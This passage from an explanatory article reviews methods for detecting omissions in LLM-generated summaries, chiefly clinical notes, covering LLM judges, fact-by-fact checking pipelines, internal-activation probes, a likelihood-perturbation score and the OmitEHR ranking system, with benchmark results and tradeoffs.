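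In practice, the judge has only one note and no complete version to compare it with, and it either flags the note or doesn't. A high detection rate means little if the judge flags complete notes just as often, so the second measure reports both rates. The researchers call a judge usable if it does better than chance while flagging no more than 10% of complete notes.

The researchers tested eight designs, covering every combination of three choices: whether the judge looked only for errors or also for omissions, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether it answered once or eight times. The benchmark had 293 omissions, 202 additions or alterations, and 112 clean notes. Across the designs, paired discrimination ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

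| What the judge looked for | Form of answer | Pairs: added or altered | Pairs: omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | Yes/no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Errors | Score, eight times | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Errors and omissions | Yes/no, eight times | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Errors and omissions | Score, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

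Asking the judges about omissions mostly made them flag more notes, whether or not anything was missing. In the third row, the judge caught 42% of the omissions but also rejected nearly a third of the complete notes.

Other changes to the wording did little. The prompt for Composo's own faithfulness judge included the line "omissions are NOT errors". Detection was 16.4% with that line, 13.1% without it, and 25.6% when an instruction to report omissions replaced it. But all three versions flagged 12.1% of clean notes, which is too many for a usable judge. Automatic prompt rewriting also produced no gain that held up on new notes.

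All these results come from one GPT-family model with its reasoning turned off. When Fox and colleagues tried two of the designs on a Gemini model, the gap between detecting added content and detecting omissions was just as wide, but one design caught about 20% of the notes with omissions while flagging at most 3.6% of the clean ones. Omissions therefore seem hard for models in general to detect, although not every model fails completely on single notes.

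People may not share models' difficulty with omissions. In a separate study of AI-drafted messages to patients, physicians detected omissions about as well as factual errors. However, the task was different, and the physicians caught only a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

### Why checking facts one at a time helps

A model asked "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" can search for the word and answer according to whether it finds it, but "Is anything missing?" gives it nothing to look up. The specific question is much like questions about stated content, and judges already answer those well.

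Fox and colleagues separated the effect of having a list of facts from the effect of checking each one. The table shows paired discrimination on 131 omissions they had not used in the automatic prompt rewriting.

| What the judge had and what it returned | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|
| Both texts; one overall score | 0.570 |
| Both texts and a list of facts; one overall score | 0.634 |
| Both texts and extended reasoning; one overall score | 0.670 |
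| Both texts, a list of facts and extended reasoning; one overall score | 0.699 |
| A list of facts; a separate verdict on each | 0.786 |

The list alone accounts for about a third of the improvement from the first row to the last, and the separate verdicts account for most of the rest. Even with a list, a judge that had to return one overall score used only four different scores for 198 notes, so one missing fact may not change the score. Extended reasoning also helped detect omissions, but it improved the detection of added and altered content too, so it didn't narrow the gap.

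The result fits the earlier comparison of comprehensiveness metrics, where the single prompt that did well also asked for a list of covered and missing statements rather than an overall rating.

### Two methods that work

The first method, which Fox and colleagues call the pipeline, runs in separate steps. An LLM lists about 39 facts from the transcript without seeing the note. A second call drops weak or duplicated facts and grades the rest by severity. Another step then classifies each fact as present, partly present or absent in the note, and the pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

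The last rule, about critical facts, caught 20.6% of the 131 omissions in the previous table, at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. Using the same verdicts, a threshold on the average coverage score caught only 7.6% at the same false-alarm rate. One missing fact among 38 hardly changes the average, which was 0.953 for clean notes and 0.929 for notes with an omission.

The second method is a single prompt produced by the rewriting program. It tells the model to list the facts in the transcript and check the note for each one. The prompt did badly with reasoning turned off, because the model had no room to carry out the instruction. With extended reasoning, most clean notes scored exactly 10 out of 10, so the researchers flagged any note that scored below 10 in at least two of three runs.

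| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Clean notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Cost | $0.45 a note | About $0.05 a call |
| What the user sees | The missing fact, its severity and a quotation | A score below 10 |

Whether the pipeline or the single prompt is better depends partly on how common omissions are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 notes have an omission. The pipeline would catch about 25 of them and wrongly flag 24 complete notes, while the single prompt would catch 37 and wrongly flag 56. If half the notes had omissions, about 90% of the pipeline's flags and 86% of the prompt's would be correct, and the prompt's higher detection rate would matter more. The pipeline's flags would still be easier to check, because a clinician can check a named omission, such as an allergy, in seconds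 but would have to reread the whole transcript to check a score of 9 from the prompt.

The pipeline may have done well partly because the researchers built the benchmark in a similar way. For both, the same LLM first listed the facts in a transcript. However, a cruder recipe with different prompts and a different model for listing the facts did about as well on the paired measure. Fox, a physician, also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best overall-score judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which, and agreed with the pipeline on all ten. This evidence is weaker because Fox also designed the study and nobody outside the group has reviewed the verdicts.

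### Facts that appear twice

Neither method can find an omission when the note restates the fact elsewhere. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes of this kind, and the single prompt flagged 4 (7%), barely above its false-alarm rate. By comparison, it caught 53% of complete removals and 28% of those that left a fragment.

It isn't obvious that a judge should flag these notes, because a reader who finishes the summary will learn the December condition even if it appears in the last paragraph. Fox and colleagues reply that the surviving mention was under a different heading in 55 of 61 cases. A doctor who checks only the examination section won't see a finding that now appears only in the assessment.

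Both points are reasonable, but they suggest that the fact is misplaced rather than omitted. A completeness score for the whole note would credit the fact, but checking each section separately might find such cases. Excluding the restated facts from the calculation raises detection to 44% for the single prompt and 31% for the pipeline.

### Real notes

Fox and colleagues also tried both methods on 261 notes from three commercial scribes. An earlier review had verified an omission in 87 of these notes. Detection rose to 51.7% for the pipeline and 85.1% for the single prompt, but the two methods also flagged 22.4% and 44.2%, respectively, of the notes that the review had cleared. Real notes leave out many small things, so a rule that was set using nearly perfect notes flags too many real ones.

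With a new threshold, the single prompt caught 32.2% at a false-alarm rate of 5.2%, while the best overall-score judge caught 29.9% at 9.8%. The single prompt is still better, but by much less than the benchmark suggests. The false-alarm rates may be overstated, because some of the cleared notes probably do have omissions. In the review that supplied these notes, the share of notes with something worth reporting ranged from 27.8% to 96.5%, depending on how strict the standard was.

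The benchmark would handle F4 well, since the condition is an eight-word quotation from the notice. It couldn't include F6, because no single quotation of 25 words could cover the three sentences behind it, which total 29 words and aren't next to each other. The pipeline would probably list the distance and the bus as separate facts, and it would flag a summary that lacked them only if it graded one of them critical. The single prompt leaves the model freer to list a consequence, but nobody has tested whether it does. The quotation requirement is sensible for medical notes, because a diagnosis that nobody made shouldn't count as missing.

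### What judges prefer and what they represent

Having a judge choose between two summaries takes fewer resources. *Blind to the Human Touch* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine small models, with about 1 to 12 billion parameters, on pairs of human and machine summaries of about 100 words each. The judges rarely chose the human summary. For all but the smallest model, the preference for machine summaries grew as the two summaries shared fewer words. When the summaries shared many words, the judges tended to choose by position, favoring either the first or the second.

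This could make omissions harder to detect. When a human summary includes a conclusion that the machine summary left out, the two will usually share fewer words, and these judges favour the machine summary most when the overlap is low. But Fang and colleagues compared the judges' choices only with word overlap, and did not ask people which summary was better. Some of the human summaries came from a news dataset whose reference summaries aren't always good, so preferring the machine summary could sometimes be correct.

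A judge model may also encode an omission internally without reflecting it in its score. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, looked for this in Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 as the models scored 1,600 news summaries. They trained probes to predict experts' ratings from a few dozen features of each model's internal activations. In seven of eight cases, the probes' predictions matched the experts' ratings better than the model's own scores did.

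The difference was smallest for relevance, which matters most here because it measures whether a summary keeps the important content. Agreement on relevance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 for Gemma and from 0.52 to 0.59 for Qwen, and both gains were within the margin of error. Agreement on fluency rose from below zero to about 0.6. These two models therefore show little sign of hidden knowledge about missing content. A relevance rating also doesn't identify which fact is missing. If experts marked a summary down for lacking F6, a probe could at best reproduce the lower rating.

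### Changing the source and watching the summary

A November 2026 method from Karkehabadi and colleagues tests for omissions without asking a model for a verdict. It replaces one fact in the source with a plausible alternative and measures whether the summary becomes less likely given the altered source. The likelihood should fall if the summary conveys the original fact and change little if the summary omits it.

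An LLM can calculate how probable each token of an existing summary is, given the source and the preceding tokens. The average log-probability of a summary $S$ with $T$ tokens $s_1, \ldots, s_T$, given a source $X$, is

$$\ell(S \mid X) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(s_t \mid X, s_{<t})$$

Let $X^{(k)}$ be the source with the fact $f$ replaced by the $k$th of $K$ alternatives. The average drop in likelihood is

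$$\Delta(S; f) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[ \ell(S \mid X) - \ell(S \mid X^{(k)}) \right]$$

and the omission score is $-\Delta$, so a higher score means the summary more probably omits the fact.

For F4, the alternative could be a notice with "October" in place of "December". If the average log-probability of a summary that includes the condition falls from −1.50 to −1.80, its $\Delta$ is 0.30. Summary B never mentions a month, so its average might fall only from −1.60 to −1.61, for a $\Delta$ of 0.01. Because the formula averages over every token, the same total drop in log-probability would produce a smaller $\Delta$ in a longer summary.

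The researchers tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries. The two summaries in each pair were the same except that one conveyed a chosen fact and the other omitted it. The facts were well suited to studying the loss of secondary content because 24 were qualifications and 24 were reasons for decisions. The rest were mainly quantities. Four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters calculated the likelihoods.

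With up to three alternatives per fact, the models reached an AUROC of 0.764 to 0.825. AUROC is the probability that a summary with the omission scores higher than one without it, and 0.5 is chance. The best other method, which used a small entailment model to check whether the summary conveyed the fact, reached 0.640.

Two checks show that the score depends on the relevant part of the source. Using an alternative meant for a different fact lowered AUROC to between 0.533 and 0.553, and deleting unrelated text gave an AUROC of about 0.5. Deleting the fact itself worked about as well as replacing it, so the carefully written alternatives may be unnecessary.

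The third check is more damaging. If a summary of the notice says the bus "was withdrawn" and someone changes the notice to say it "was scrapped", the fact is the same but the summary's wording becomes less likely. To correct for this, Karkehabadi and colleagues subtracted the effect of rewording a fact from the effect of changing it. With this correction, the AUROC of the single-alternative score fell from 0.713–0.779 to 0.591–0.624. Much of the signal therefore came from summaries that copied the source's words, and the corrected score did no better than the small entailment model.

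The comparison also left out the most obvious alternative, which is to ask a current large model directly whether the summary conveys the fact. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo matched key facts to summaries about as consistently as people did, so a current model might well score above 0.825. The approach could still be useful as a second check, since it doesn't depend on a judge's stated verdict.

The method, COVERAGE-TRACE, needs a fact stated in the source, so it can't test F6 directly, but it could test F6's premises. If the notice said that the bus now ran twice as often, C's sentence about residents without a car should become much less likely, although C never mentions a bus. Methods that match words, including the program that labelled omissions in OLDS, couldn't detect this connection. However, a summary that only reported the lost bus would also become less likely, so the score would show that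 a summary depends on the premise but not that it draws the conclusion. Nobody seems to have tested premises this way.

### Learning what matters from past summaries

None of these methods specifies how to decide which facts matter. OmitEHR, a system by Lin and colleagues also from November 2026, checks summaries of hospital stays. It learned which facts matter from summaries clinicians wrote before LLMs were in wide use, so it didn't simply learn which facts LLMs tend to include.

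The researchers trained a small language model, already specialised in medical text, to predict which sentences in a patient's record a summary would use directly or indirectly. For the training data, GPT-5-mini labelled each sentence in the records of 5,000 stays by whether the clinician's summary used it directly, indirectly or not at all. An additional network let the prediction for each sentence depend on the rest of the record.

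For a new hospital stay, OmitEHR ranks every sentence in the record. An LLM then checks only the top 100 against the new summary, however long the record is. Any sentences that the summary doesn't cover at all become candidate omissions.

On 750 stays held out of training, the ranking reached an AUROC of 0.828, compared with 0.806 for GPT-5-mini on the same task. Simple rules did much worse, with sentence length reaching 0.593 and how often a sentence recurred in the record reaching 0.506. Peyrard offers frequency as one interpretation of a unit's weight in the source, but on this evidence it is a poor guide to importance in medical records.

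The top 100 sentences contained about 52% of those that the clinicians had used. A list of 100 can't hold them all, because an average record has more than 200. The labels are also imperfect, because GPT-5-mini, which made them, agreed only moderately with clinicians.

In a more direct test, two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates for each of 25 summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. They compared OmitEHR with a pipeline in which GPT-5-mini judged the importance of every sentence.

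| | OmitEHR | LLM for every sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates that at least one clinician confirmed | 56.4% | 33.2% |
| Candidates that both confirmed | 28.4% | 6.8% |
| Confirmed omissions per summary (at least one clinician) | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Summaries with an omission that both confirmed | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

Checking a summary took 18 to 20 seconds and cost $0.03 to $0.13, depending on the LLM. Using an LLM for every sentence cost 5.6 to 6.7 times as much and took 1.6 to 1.7 times as long.

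These results are encouraging for a practical tool, but they have limits. The two clinicians often disagreed: of the candidates that at least one of them confirmed, both confirmed only about half. They saw a short LLM-written explanation of each candidate, which may have swayed them, and the test included no deliberately unimportant sentences to check how readily they would confirm those too. They also didn't read the full records for other omissions, so the test doesn't show what share of all omissions the system finds.

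A library version of OmitEHR could learn to rank conditions low, just as a summariser trained on a press officer's references could. Even with better training data, it could fail to detect that summary B omits F4. The third sentence of the notice contains both the saving and the condition, but B gives only the saving. OmitEHR defines such a sentence as indirectly covered, because it supports a claim in B and adds a detail that B lacks. The system raises only sentences with no coverage. It would be more likely to detect the omission in summary A, which doesn't mention the saving, because the whole sentence could become a candidate.

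OmitEHR can't produce F6 either, because its candidates are sentences from the source. But it might come closer than the clinical-note pipeline. If past summaries often reported that residents would lose access to a service, the source sentences about distances and bus routes would count as indirectly used, and the model would learn to rank them highly. For summary A, it could then list both the distance and the withdrawn bus as candidates. A person who saw the two together would have a good chance of working out what they mean for someone without a car.
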